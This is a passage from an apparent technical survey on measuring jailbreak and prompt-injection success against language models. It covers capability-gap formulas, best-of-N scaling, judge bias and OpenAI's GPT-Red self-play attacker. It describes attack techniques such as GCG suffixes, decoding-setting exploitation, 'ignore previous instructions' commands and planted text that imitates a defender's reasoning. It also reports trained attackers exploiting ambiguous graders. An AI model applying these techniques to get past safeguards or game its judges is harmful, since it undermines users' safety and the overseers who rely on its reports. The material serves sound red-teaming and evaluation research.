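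The expression in the large brackets is a single number, so a wrong score for the target would not change how well the line fits. A different $b$ would make up for the error.

Evidence that a target's own ability protects it must therefore come from comparing targets. If success depends on the gap in ability between attacker and target, $b$ should be about the same for every target, but it varies a fair amount. It is positive for 19 of the 23 targets and not for the other four. An attacker that exactly matches its target in ability would succeed 50% of the time if $b$ is zero and 77% of the time if $b$ is 1.23.

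Four early Llama models depart from the pattern so far that the researchers treat them as outliers. Meta trained its early Llama chat models heavily to refuse, which probably made them harder to jailbreak than their modest benchmark scores would suggest. The formula has no term for safety training, so any effect of that training ends up in $b$, and nobody can determine $b$ from a benchmark before attacking the model.

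The slopes also vary between targets, so the lines for two targets can cross, which reverses the targets' ranking as in the example of the invented attackers X and Y. A tester who used the median slope for both targets could not predict this reversal, even if they knew both attackers' general ability.

### Which abilities, which judge, which method

Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with scores on the science and engineering parts. The researchers conclude that developers should measure and control how well their models persuade and manipulate. The correlation would make sense if persuading a model resembled persuading a person, and the persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues borrowed from social science did work well on models.

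The correlation is weak evidence for that, though. Models that do well in one group of subjects usually do well in the others, so it is hard to separate the subjects' effects with only 22 attackers. MMLU-Pro also tests knowledge of subjects such as psychology and economics, and a model could have that knowledge without being persuasive. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on social science and another on physics, then have both attack the same targets.

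The researchers also varied the judge inside the loop. A stronger judge was better at picking the most effective of the 25 prompts, but it did not increase the share of goals for which at least one prompt worked. A stronger judge would therefore help a real adversary who can send only one message before losing an account. A tester who counts a goal as achieved if any of the 25 prompts worked can use a cheaper judge in the loop, as long as the final judge is reliable.

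The attack method made a more basic difference, because stronger methods shifted the whole curve and gave the same attacker more success against the same target. The values of $k$ and $b$ therefore apply only to a particular target, method and budget of 25 tries. Someone who runs a different method for 200 tries can still expect a more capable attacker to do better, but can't use the published medians to predict the success rate.

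### Will human red-teamers stop being useful?

Panfilov and colleagues conclude from the curve that attackers of fixed ability, such as people, may become ineffective against future models, and that better open models will make existing systems less safe.

The second conclusion follows more directly from the measurements. A published success rate can go out of date even when the target model stays the same. Suppose a deployed model scores 0.80 and the best freely available attacker scores 0.62. The formula gives that attacker a success rate of 32%. If someone releases an open model a year later that also scores 0.80, the rate rises to 69%. This is a good reason to print the attacker's name and the date of the test beside the success rate.

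The conclusion about people needs more assumptions. The researchers put a person on the curve by assigning them a benchmark score of 0.898, but they give no source for that number. The same figure appears in the paper that introduced MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, as an estimate of how well experts would do if each answered the questions in their own field. If the number comes from there, it estimates the combined score of a group of specialists on a different test.

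A person might score far lower and still be a good red-teamer, and the forecast is very sensitive to the attacker's score. Against a target at 0.95, an attacker at 0.898 is predicted to succeed 37% of the time, one at 0.80 to succeed 13% of the time, and one at 0.60 to succeed 3% of the time. The last figure is probably too low for skilled red-teamers with no particular gift for physics exams, since such people can be seen breaking chatbots.

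The forecast also depends only on the gap between attacker and target, not on how capable they are overall. An attacker at 0.898 against a target at 0.95 has the same gap as an attacker at 0.43 against a target at 0.62. The formula therefore gives an expert human attacking a very strong model the same chance of success as a mediocre model attacking a middling one. That could be true, but the strongest attacker in the study scored only about 0.62, so the evidence for it comes entirely from the lower end of the scale.

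People's ability to attack a model isn't fixed either. They can study a defence for weeks, share tricks and use a model as an assistant. No benchmark score would have predicted how much the government red-teamers gained by writing new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. And a forecast for one person is of little use in predicting the success of a crowd like the one Nasr and colleagues recruited.

The worry that models will outclass human red-teamers is still reasonable. Target models are improving much faster than people are, and a developer who relies on a handful of contractors could well see the contractors' success rate fall for that reason. But a falling rate would be hard to interpret, because it could also mean that the model had become safer.

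### How far the curve stretches

The attackers' low scores are partly a result of the method. Training away a model's refusals generally requires its weights, which the developers of the strongest models don't release, so those models could serve only as targets. Today's leading models score far above 0.62, and the study has no data on attackers in that range for a developer who wants to use one.

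The formula fits poorly for two of the strongest targets, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be partly because all 22 attackers were much weaker than these two models. If the attackers all fail most of the time, their success rates differ too little to show a slope. The poor fit matters because these two targets are the most like the future models in the forecast.

The benchmark scores for closed models are also not quite comparable with the rest. The researchers scored the attackers without chain of thought, so the models could not write out their reasoning before answering. For closed targets, they took scores from developers' documents or from vals.ai, a company that publishes benchmark results, and those tests usually allow written reasoning. Reasoning tends to raise MMLU-Pro scores, so these targets may look further ahead of the attackers than they were.

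A difference in how two groups ran an exam could raise the fitted $b$ by more than its median value. If reasoning raises a target's score from 0.75 to 0.85, its logit rises by 0.64, and with a slope of 1.73, $b$ has to rise by 1.1 to compensate.

Logits also magnify small differences near the top of the scale. The step from 0.93 to 0.95 is about four times as large, in logits, as the step from 0.62 to 0.64. An attacker at 0.62 succeeds 69% of the time against a target with the same score and 66% of the time against a target at 0.64. For an attacker at 0.93, success drops from 69% against an equal to 54% against a target at 0.95. If one question in fifty has a wrong answer key, that error alone could account for a gap of 0.02 in scores. As leading models get closer to the maximum, MMLU-Pro will become less and less useful for judging which of them is the better attacker.

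The formula may not work for attackers with specialised training. The 22 models had learned not to refuse, but nobody had trained them to succeed at attacks the way OpenAI trained GPT-Red. A benchmark score doesn't reflect such training, so an attacker with a modest score could be far more dangerous than the formula predicts. Conversely, a capable model that still refuses to attack will succeed much less often than predicted.

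### Target size and attack computation

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues approached the question from the target's side in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024; ICML 2025), studying whether larger models are harder to attack and what happens when the attacker uses more computation. Their attackers were search programs such as GCG, which have no general ability that an exam could measure. The success of these programs shows that an attacker can replace ability with computation, at least when it has the access that the method requires.

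Most of the targets were classifiers, models that give one of two answers, such as whether an email is spam. They were built from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. An attack added a short string to the input and counted as a success only if the model had answered correctly before the string was added. Without that rule, a small model's ordinary mistakes would have counted as successful attacks.

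Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model more than 50 times as large as another was easier to fool. In a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed.

The exception was the task closest to jailbreaking, the only one in which chat models had to refuse harmful questions. On that task, every increase in size made the model harder to break. Howe and colleagues suspect this is because the chat models had received safety training and the classifiers had not. In a separate experiment, they trained classifiers on attacked examples, and the larger ones needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness.

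This suggests that more capable targets may resist attack because safety training works better on them, or because their developers did more of it, rather than because they recognize what the attacker is doing. Both explanations predict the same curve for ordinary chat models, but they differ for a very capable model with little safety training. Such a model would be safe according to the gap formula, but Howe and colleagues' findings would give no reason to trust it. The models that the formula gets wrong are the early Llama models, which have the opposite combination of modest ability and heavy safety training.

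The findings on computation were much more regular. Success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, against every size of target and with or without defensive training. A little defensive training made attacks much less likely to succeed. In one spam experiment, an attack using 0.0001% as much computation as the target's pretraining succeeded half the time. After defensive training that used 0.001% as much computation as pretraining, an attack using the same amount of computation as before succeeded less than 10% of the time.

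Howe and colleagues then asked how much more compute an attacker needs to keep its success rate at 2% as the defender trains for longer. At every model size they studied, the attacker could keep up by increasing its compute by a smaller factor than the defender did. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and if that continued, it would eventually pass to the defender. The result supports the idea that future targets will be harder to break, provided developers keep training them against attacks.

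That training carries over only partly to attacks that place the string elsewhere in the input. Models trained against strings at the end of the input also became more robust to strings placed 90% of the way through, especially the larger models. No model of any size transferred its robustness effectively to strings at the beginning. An attacker who finds a new form of attack may therefore succeed despite the training, and at a rate that a curve fitted to the old attack doesn't predict.

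The benefit of size also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that a larger size did not help equally against GCG and ready-made templates. They consider this consistent with the results of Howe and colleagues.

A fuller formula would have a term for computation next to the one for ability:

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\,\delta + c \log C + b,$$

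where $C$ is the attacker's computation per goal and $c$ measures how much it helps. Neither study can supply it. Panfilov and colleagues varied ability under a fixed limit of 25 tries, and Howe and colleagues varied computation with attackers that have no ability score. The ratio of $k$ to $c$ would show how much extra computation a weaker attacker needs to match a stronger one. Until someone measures both in one experiment, a tester who has to make do with a weak attacker can't tell whether a larger budget would make up the difference.

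## When can two attack success rates be compared?

A tester who gives an attacker more tries will usually report a higher success rate, even with the same attacker and target. The number of tries is therefore the first thing to check when two published rates differ. A difference in tries is also one of the few that a reader can sometimes correct for with arithmetic.

### From one try to a hundred

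Suppose an attacker has a probability $p$ of achieving a certain goal on any one try. It fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the probability that $K$ tries all fail is $(1-p)^K$, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

A 1% chance per try becomes a 63% chance over 100 tries.

A published rate is an average over many goals, and this formula doesn't hold for the average. Suppose two targets have the same average single-try rate, 1%, over the same 100 goals. Against the *even* target, each try at any goal has a 1% chance of success, while against the *lopsided* target, one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do. After 100 tries at each goal, the attacker has achieved about 63 goals against the even target and still only one against the lopsided target.

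Real targets fall in between. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench goals and found that the formula described each goal well. The average success rate over goals improved much more slowly. For most models, its gap from 100% shrank as a power of the number of tries, while the gap for each goal shrank exponentially. Attacks on the easy goals succeed within a few tries, and after that the average depends on goals where each try has a tiny chance of success.

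To see where the power comes from, let $p$ vary across goals according to a Beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, and a small $\alpha$ means that many goals have a chance close to zero. The expected share of goals that the attacker has still not achieved after $K$ tries is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^K\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+K)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}.$$

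Here $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The $K$ failures add $K$ to the exponent of $1-p$, so the integral gives the same kind of constant, $B(\alpha,\beta+K)$. Once $K$ is much larger than $\beta$, the ratio $B(\alpha,\beta+K)/B(\alpha,\beta)$ is roughly proportional to $K^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the attacker then needs 100 times as many tries to cut the share of unachieved goals to a tenth.

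All four targets in this table have a single-try rate of 1%. The two Beta rows use the exact formula, with $\beta$ set so that the average rate is 1%.

| How the chance varies across goals | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Beta, α = 0.5 | 9% | 43% | 78% |
| Beta, α = 0.1 | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| One goal in 100 always succeeds | 1% | 1% | 1% |

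Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears only if enough goals have a near-zero chance of success. In their data, attackers broke Llama 3 8B on every goal within the budget, and the success rate against it rose faster than any power law.

According to Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the share of unachieved goals eventually falls exponentially with the number of tries if even the hardest goal has some minimum chance of success on each try. They report that adding GCG suffixes to the prompts produced this exponential fall on Llama 3.2 3B, while GPT-Turbo-4.5 still followed the slower power law under attack. A better attack can therefore change the shape of the success-rate curve as well as raise it. When the shape changes, the attack's advantage at one budget is a poor guide to its advantage at another.

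The ranking of two attackers can reverse as the number of tries increases. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, attacked GPT-4.1 mini with a program that randomly scrambles letters and capitals, and with a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. The trained model did better on a single try. By 15 tries the scrambler had overtaken it, and after 1,000 tries the scrambler had achieved 93% of the goals and the trained model 75%. Correctly counted results from one try and from 1,000 tries would therefore rank the attackers differently.

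Readers can often move such results to a common budget if the testers publish how many tries succeeded on each goal. If $c$ of $n$ independent tries at a goal succeeded, an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

With three successes in 100 tries, the estimate for ten tries is 27%. The formula only works for budgets up to $n$, so one can scale a large test down to match a small one but not scale a small test up.

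### What zero successes show

Evaluators of strong defences sometimes record no successes at all. An attacker with chance $p$ per try fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that the failures leave reasonably possible:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Zero successes in 300 tries put the chance per try below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The exact version of the calculation produced the 22% limit for the 12 failed attempts in *Composable Trust for Language Models*.

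Even if an attacker's success rate is limited to 1% per try, it could have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent tries. The limit also applies only to the attacker whose tries were used to estimate it.

The tries have to be independent too. Three tries at each of 100 goals provide less information than one try at each of 300, because an attack that has failed on a goal once will probably fail on it again. If the attack either always or never succeeds on a given goal, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit on the success rate is 3% instead of 1%.

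Independence fails completely when the tester uses greedy decoding, a common setting that makes the target choose the most likely next word every time. The target then gives essentially the same answer to the same prompt, so 300 tries amount to one. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) put 100 harmful requests to four small open models this way, and all four scored 0%. It then traced the likely alternative answers as a branching tree and added up the probability of the branches that a judge called harmful. The total was 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models and 21% for Mistral 7B. The method needs the model's probabilities for each next word, so an outsider can't run it on a closed model that hides them, and it skips unlikely branches. But a user who talks to Mistral at ordinary settings is sampling from the branches that the 0% score missed.

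Very high rates also hide differences between models. With 18 jailbreak templates and repeated sampling, the attack success rate reached 100% for both Qwen models and Mistral. But the harmful probability under the most effective template was about 91% for the Qwen models and 78% for Mistral, so Mistral now looked somewhat better than the other two, though it had looked worst without templates.

Small success counts are not much better than zeros for ranking targets. Suppose an attacker succeeds three times in 300 tries against one target and never in 300 against another. If the targets were equally tough, all three successes would be against the same target a quarter of the time.

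### What a success rate estimates

More tries would settle that last question, but they would not help if the two rates measured different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from NeurIPS 2025, addresses this problem. It treats a success rate as an estimate of a quantity that the tester should define beforehand. The definition has to cover what counts as success, which population of goals the test goals represent, what the attacker may do, and how the tester turns many tries at a goal into one verdict.

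They argue that a comparison is sound if it meets two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing, so that a difference between them would support the claim being made. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures its quantity. In their drug trial example, if researchers compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, the comparison lacks coherence, and enrolling more patients won't fix it.

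Running the same test on both models isn't enough to meet the conditions. If a developer trains the new version of a model on the benchmark's prompts, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing on both versions. An identical test isn't always necessary either, because comparing a model's behaviour in English and French requires different prompts for each language but the same definition of failure.

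### One answer against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues that introduced the Generation Exploitation attack. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the target's decoding settings, which control how randomly it picks each word. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

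For each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the attack counted as a success if the judge also found that answer harmful. GCG optimised its suffix for 500 steps and then drew one answer from the target. Generation Exploitation's success rate of 0.89 therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while GCG's 0.31 estimates how often a single answer is.

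Under the repeated-attempt formula, a request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer per attempt has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts. If all requests were equally easy, a chance of about 0.6% per attempt would have been enough for a score of 0.89. GCG may or may not be the better attack per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps works, which would give both attacks the same number of chances.

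They also repeated part of the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, with 100 harmful requests and 49 answers per request at each setting. The single-answer success rate stayed at about 0.2 for nearly all settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. The average therefore barely changed, but success rates became more even across requests, which made repeated attempts more effective. Huang and colleagues had taken the higher rates as a sign that some settings made the model more vulnerable, but much of the effect came from counting a request as a success if any of its answers succeeded.

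A large comparison by Chu and colleagues has a similar flaw. They gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per goal on eight models, but their baseline sent the plain harmful request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain request 50 tries as well, with very random sampling, against Llama 2 7B Chat. It succeeded on 0.83 of the goals. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 may not be meaningful, but most of the methods appear to have done worse than repeating the plain request. Anyone who proposes a new attack and counts any success in $K$ tries should first show that it beats plain resampling with the same $K$.

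Papers can use the same name for different counting rules. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a rule under which a different attack may succeed on each goal, while the GPTFuzzer paper uses it for the success rate of the single best attack template across all goals. Ten templates that each work on a different tenth of the goals would score 100% under Chu and colleagues' rule and 10% under GPTFuzzer's. The rate for the single best template will be too high if testers choose the template using the same goals on which they report the rate, because its success on those goals will be partly luck.

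### Goals that are not failures

Even when two testers use the same counting rule, the requests they test may not represent the failures they want to measure. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. When sent once without a jailbreak, these requests were counted as successful 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political activities category, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could do something forbidden.

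Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 0.80 for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce an explicit rule. Chouldechova and colleagues interpret much of that success as the models answering permissible questions. Claims that a model is more vulnerable to one type of harm than another have the same weakness, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests across types. A difference in success rates between crime and adult content may only mean that the benchmark's requests about adult content were milder.

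### When the judge treats two targets differently

Let $R$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the tester can expect to measure on single answers is

$$\text{measured rate}=tR+f(1-R).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two targets with the same true rate of 0.50. On target A's answers, the judge has $t=0.76$ and $f=0.16$, so the measured rate is $0.38+0.08=0.46$. On target B's answers, the judge has $t=0.90$ and $f=0.30$, so the measured rate is $0.45+0.15=0.60$. The judge classifies 80% of each target's answers correctly, since $(0.76+0.84)/2$ and $(0.90+0.70)/2$ both equal 0.80. Readers given only the judge's overall accuracy could not tell that the 14-point difference came from the judge.

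The distortion is worse for targets that rarely fail. If the true attack success rate were 2% for both targets, the same judge would give measured rates of 17% for A and 31% for B, and nearly all of the successes it counted would be false alarms.

A tester who knows $t$ and $f$ for each target can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$R=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{t-f}.$$

This gives 0.50 for both A and B. But estimating $t$ and $f$ requires human-labelled answers from each target, and a target that almost always refuses provides few real successes for estimating $t$. When successes are rare, it is often simpler for a person to read every answer the judge flagged. This removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the successes the judge missed.

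Judges do treat real targets differently, so the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The choice of judge can also determine whether an attack seems to work at all. In a study by Mei and colleagues, a judge that searched for fixed phrases scored the persuasive prompts of Zeng and colleagues at 0% on every model, while a different judge scored them as high as 43% on GPT models.

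False alarms accumulate over repeated tries. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will credit the attacker with about 40% of the goals after 50 tries at each, even if the target never failed. At the 7% rate that Chao and colleagues measured for Llama Guard, it would credit the attacker with 97%. Real judges make the same mistake on similar answers, so the actual inflation should be smaller. Even so, a rule that counts any success in $K$ tries needs a judge with a much lower false-alarm rate than a rule that allows only one try.

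The score of 0.83 for plain resampling may be too high, because very random settings produce strange text that judges sometimes mistake for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues did find that success rates fell only modestly when one model chose the answer and another judged it, but the two models had similar training and could make the same mistakes.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the judge matters in Garak, an open-source scanner that companies use. Garak sends a model many types of attack and reports a success rate for each. Most of its judges are simple rules, such as a search for typical refusal phrases. The researchers ran 25 types of attack on three models, which produced about 23,000 answers, and had a language model judge the same answers. The language model and Garak's judges disagreed on more than 5% of the answers for 22 of the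 25 types, and on more than half for six of them. For one type, which tests whether a model goes along with a false claim, they disagreed on 97%.

To decide which judge was right, the researchers used GPT-5.2 as a third judge, with a more detailed checklist. On answers in the 22 unstable types, Garak's own judges agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time, and the language model judge agreed with it 89% of the time. GPT-5.2 is also a language model, however, and might favour a judge similar to itself. Its labels matched a person's on 93% of 200 answers, which is reassuring, although that person was the paper's first author. The simple rules did better than the language model judge in four of the 22 types, so replacing every rule would be a mistake. A majority vote of three language models did slightly worse than the best one alone.

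Erez and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge can raise or lower reported scores by up to 33 percentage points. This is a worst case, because they base the range on the share of answers on which two judges disagree (see their appendix), and disagreements can cancel out. If one judge counts ten answers as successes that the other counts as failures, and the reverse happens with ten more, the success rate stays the same. But even a fraction of 33 points would exceed most of the differences between models that developers report.

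### Success against computation

The number of tries is a poor measure for comparing attack methods, because a try takes much more computation in some methods than in others. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. One step of GCG runs the target model on 128 candidate suffixes and computes a gradient, whereas an attack that fills in a ready-made template runs the target once. Against a base model without safety training, GCG, PAIR and templates all reached a 100% success rate within ten queries, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to achieve half the goals.

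Plotting success against computation also shows where rankings reverse. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had extra safety training. The ordinary version resisted PAIR better at small budgets, but the safety-trained version resisted it better at large ones, so a tester with a small budget would rank them differently from one with a large budget. GCG succeeded more often against the safety-trained version at every budget. After ten queries, it had succeeded on 67% of the goals, compared with 36% for the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that the safety training covered attacks in natural language but left the model vulnerable to strings of odd tokens.

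Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted curves of this kind for four types of attack: optimisation, prompts that a model keeps refining, repeated sampling and genetic search. They used a saturating exponential, which in its simplest form is

$$S(C)=S_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C/C_0}\right).$$

$S(C)$ is the attack's success score after computation $C$, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that score approaches, and $C_0$ is the computation at which it has covered 63% of the distance to the ceiling. An attack can then be described by how far it gets ($S_{\max}$) and how fast ($C_0$). Prompting-based attacks tended to use computation most efficiently. Success also depended a good deal on the goal, and misinformation was usually easier to obtain than other harms, so two curves are comparable only if they cover the same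 mix of goals.

Fitting a curve with a ceiling assumes that the attack's success rate levels off, whereas under the power law from the Beta distribution it keeps rising towards 100%. Some attacks clearly do level off. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them against Qwen3 8B, where success rose to 15% and then stayed flat however long the optimisation ran. Over a short range of budgets, though, a slowly rising power law and a curve near its ceiling can look much the same, so a fitted ceiling may reflect where the test stopped more than what the attack could do.

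Using computation as the unit is a bigger assumption. The attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, for example, was cheap to run but took months to develop. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a lookup table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that needs no computation, and that several well-known methods start from texts prepared earlier. The paper adds that developers will probably patch such texts, so the saving in computation may not last.

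Ehghaghi and colleagues use ready-made templates that people invented. They count the computation needed to run PAIR's attacker model but not to train it, which understates the computation behind any attack that relies on a capable existing model. Computation is therefore a fair measure for comparing two versions of the same method, or one method against two targets of similar size, but only a rough one for comparing a search program with the best attack a person has devised.

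### Forecasting a thousand tries from a hundred

A developer with millions of users may care about what happens after 1,000 tries per goal but only be able to afford 100. Feng and colleagues developed a forecast for this case. They make $n$ tries at each goal, count the successes, and find the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best explain the counts. They then extend the measured rate to $N$ tries with the power law:

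$$\text{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If an attacker achieves 60% of the goals in 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the share of unachieved goals is forecast to fall from 40% to 20% by 1,000 tries, which gives a success rate of 80%.

The researchers tested this on 159 HarmBench goals with all 12 combinations of three attackers, two targets and two judges. They used 100 tries per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler forecast, which applies $1-(1-p)^K$ to each goal's observed frequency, missed by 12 points. It was nearly always too low because it assigns zero probability to any goal with no successes in 100 tries. By the rule of three, such a goal could have up to a 3% chance of success per try, and 0.3% would be enough for a 95% chance of success over 1,000 tries.

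These results are good, but the test was easy. In all 12 combinations, the attacker eventually achieved at least 72% of the goals, and in several it was close to 100% long before the end. The largest error, about six points, was for the letter scrambler against GPT-4.1 mini. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work when the attacker has achieved only two or three goals in 100 tries. There would then be few successes to fit, and a forecast would be most useful to a developer.

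The method also assumes that the chances of success per try follow a Beta distribution, which implies that every goal will be broken given enough tries. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share $\pi$ of the goals is unbreakable, so the success rate levels off at $1-\pi$. A short test can't measure $\pi$ reliably, because 100 failures look the same whether the chance per try is zero or one in 100,000.

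An older way to forecast is to plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons this goes wrong. The points on the plot come from the same tries, so they are not independent, and the early part of the curve may have a different slope from the rest. Suppose the share of unachieved goals after $K$ tries is $0.9/K+0.1/K^{0.1}$. It falls from 100% at one try to 17% at ten. A straight line through those two points predicts 0.5% at 1,000 tries, but the true figure is 5%, because a small group of hard goals makes up almost all of those still unachieved.

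Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution, and they recommend spending most of the tries on the goals where no try has succeeded yet. An easy goal is almost certain to be achieved at least once in 1,000 tries, whether each try succeeds 25% or 75% of the time, so the forecast depends on the hard goals. A tester who gives every goal the same number of tries learns the least about those hard goals.

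Both forecasts assume that the attacker, target and judge stay the same, and that each attempt is independent and has a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues say this excludes adaptive jailbreaking, such as PAIR or the search that Nasr and colleagues ran. An adaptive attacker could fall back on independent attempts, so the forecasts give a rough minimum for what the attacker could achieve. That minimum no longer holds if the service closes the account after noticing the first 50 suspicious messages.

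## What changes when the attacker is trained for the job?

An attacker that learns from its failures can succeed more often than any forecast that assumes independent tries would predict. PAIR learns only within a conversation and does not carry what it learned to the next goal. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, so what it learns on one goal also helps it with others. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way, in the largest safety training run documented by July 2026.

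To train GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. They also mixed in ordinary tasks so that GPT-Red would keep following instructions and reporting honestly. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

GPT-Red trains against separate models, the *defenders*, which learn to resist its attacks as it trains. This method is called *self-play*, though the term often means one model playing against copies of itself.

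### One training round

A round of prompt-injection training goes as follows.

1. The training program picks a task, such as answering a question with the help of web search, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where outside text enters the task, such as one search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send a simulated password to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees how the defender reacted, often with the probability of each word in the defender's output, and gets feedback from judge models. It then revises the attack and tries again.
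4. When GPT-Red is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one final attack. The program throws away all the practice tries. If the final attack breaks the rules of the threat model, GPT-Red earns nothing.
5. The defender does the task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earns one if it resisted and still finished the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

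The defender runs afresh on the final attack, so a text that worked once by luck during practice may earn nothing. This gives GPT-Red a reason to look for reliable attacks. In one example, it tried five phrasings of an attack five times each, then submitted one that had worked every time. The defender can't win by refusing everything, because it has to finish the task. GPT-Red also has access to word probabilities, which few outside attackers would have.

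Early in training, GPT-Red's attacks were crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, it learned to plant text that imitates the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. Over a long training run, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist one approach and recovered when the attacker found another.

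Training also makes an attacker better at exploiting the judge. In one test, the defender had instructions not to use Unicode symbols, and an attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The program that checked the answer then recorded a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this. OpenAI has since improved the grading in these tests, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A prompted attacker might find such a loophole by chance, but a trained one is rewarded for using it again, so trained attackers need a more careful judge.

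### What practice tries are worth

Wallace and colleagues' comparison of successive and independent attempts showed that an attacker gets more out of its queries if it can see the earlier results. It's easy to see why the advantage grows with the budget. If $p_k$ is the chance that try $k$ succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k).$$

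Suppose an attacker's first try has a 5% chance of success. If later tries are independent and no better, ten tries give a 40% chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise its chance on the next try by two percentage points, ten tries give 78%. After only two tries, the figures are 10% and 12%, so a tester with a small budget would hardly notice the difference.

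Some goals are practically out of reach without feedback. In another example, GPT-Red worked out a defender's secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. Even just halving the possibilities each time would find one PIN among 10,000 in at most 14 steps, whereas guessing one by one would take about 5,000 tries on average.

### Why one defender makes a narrow attacker

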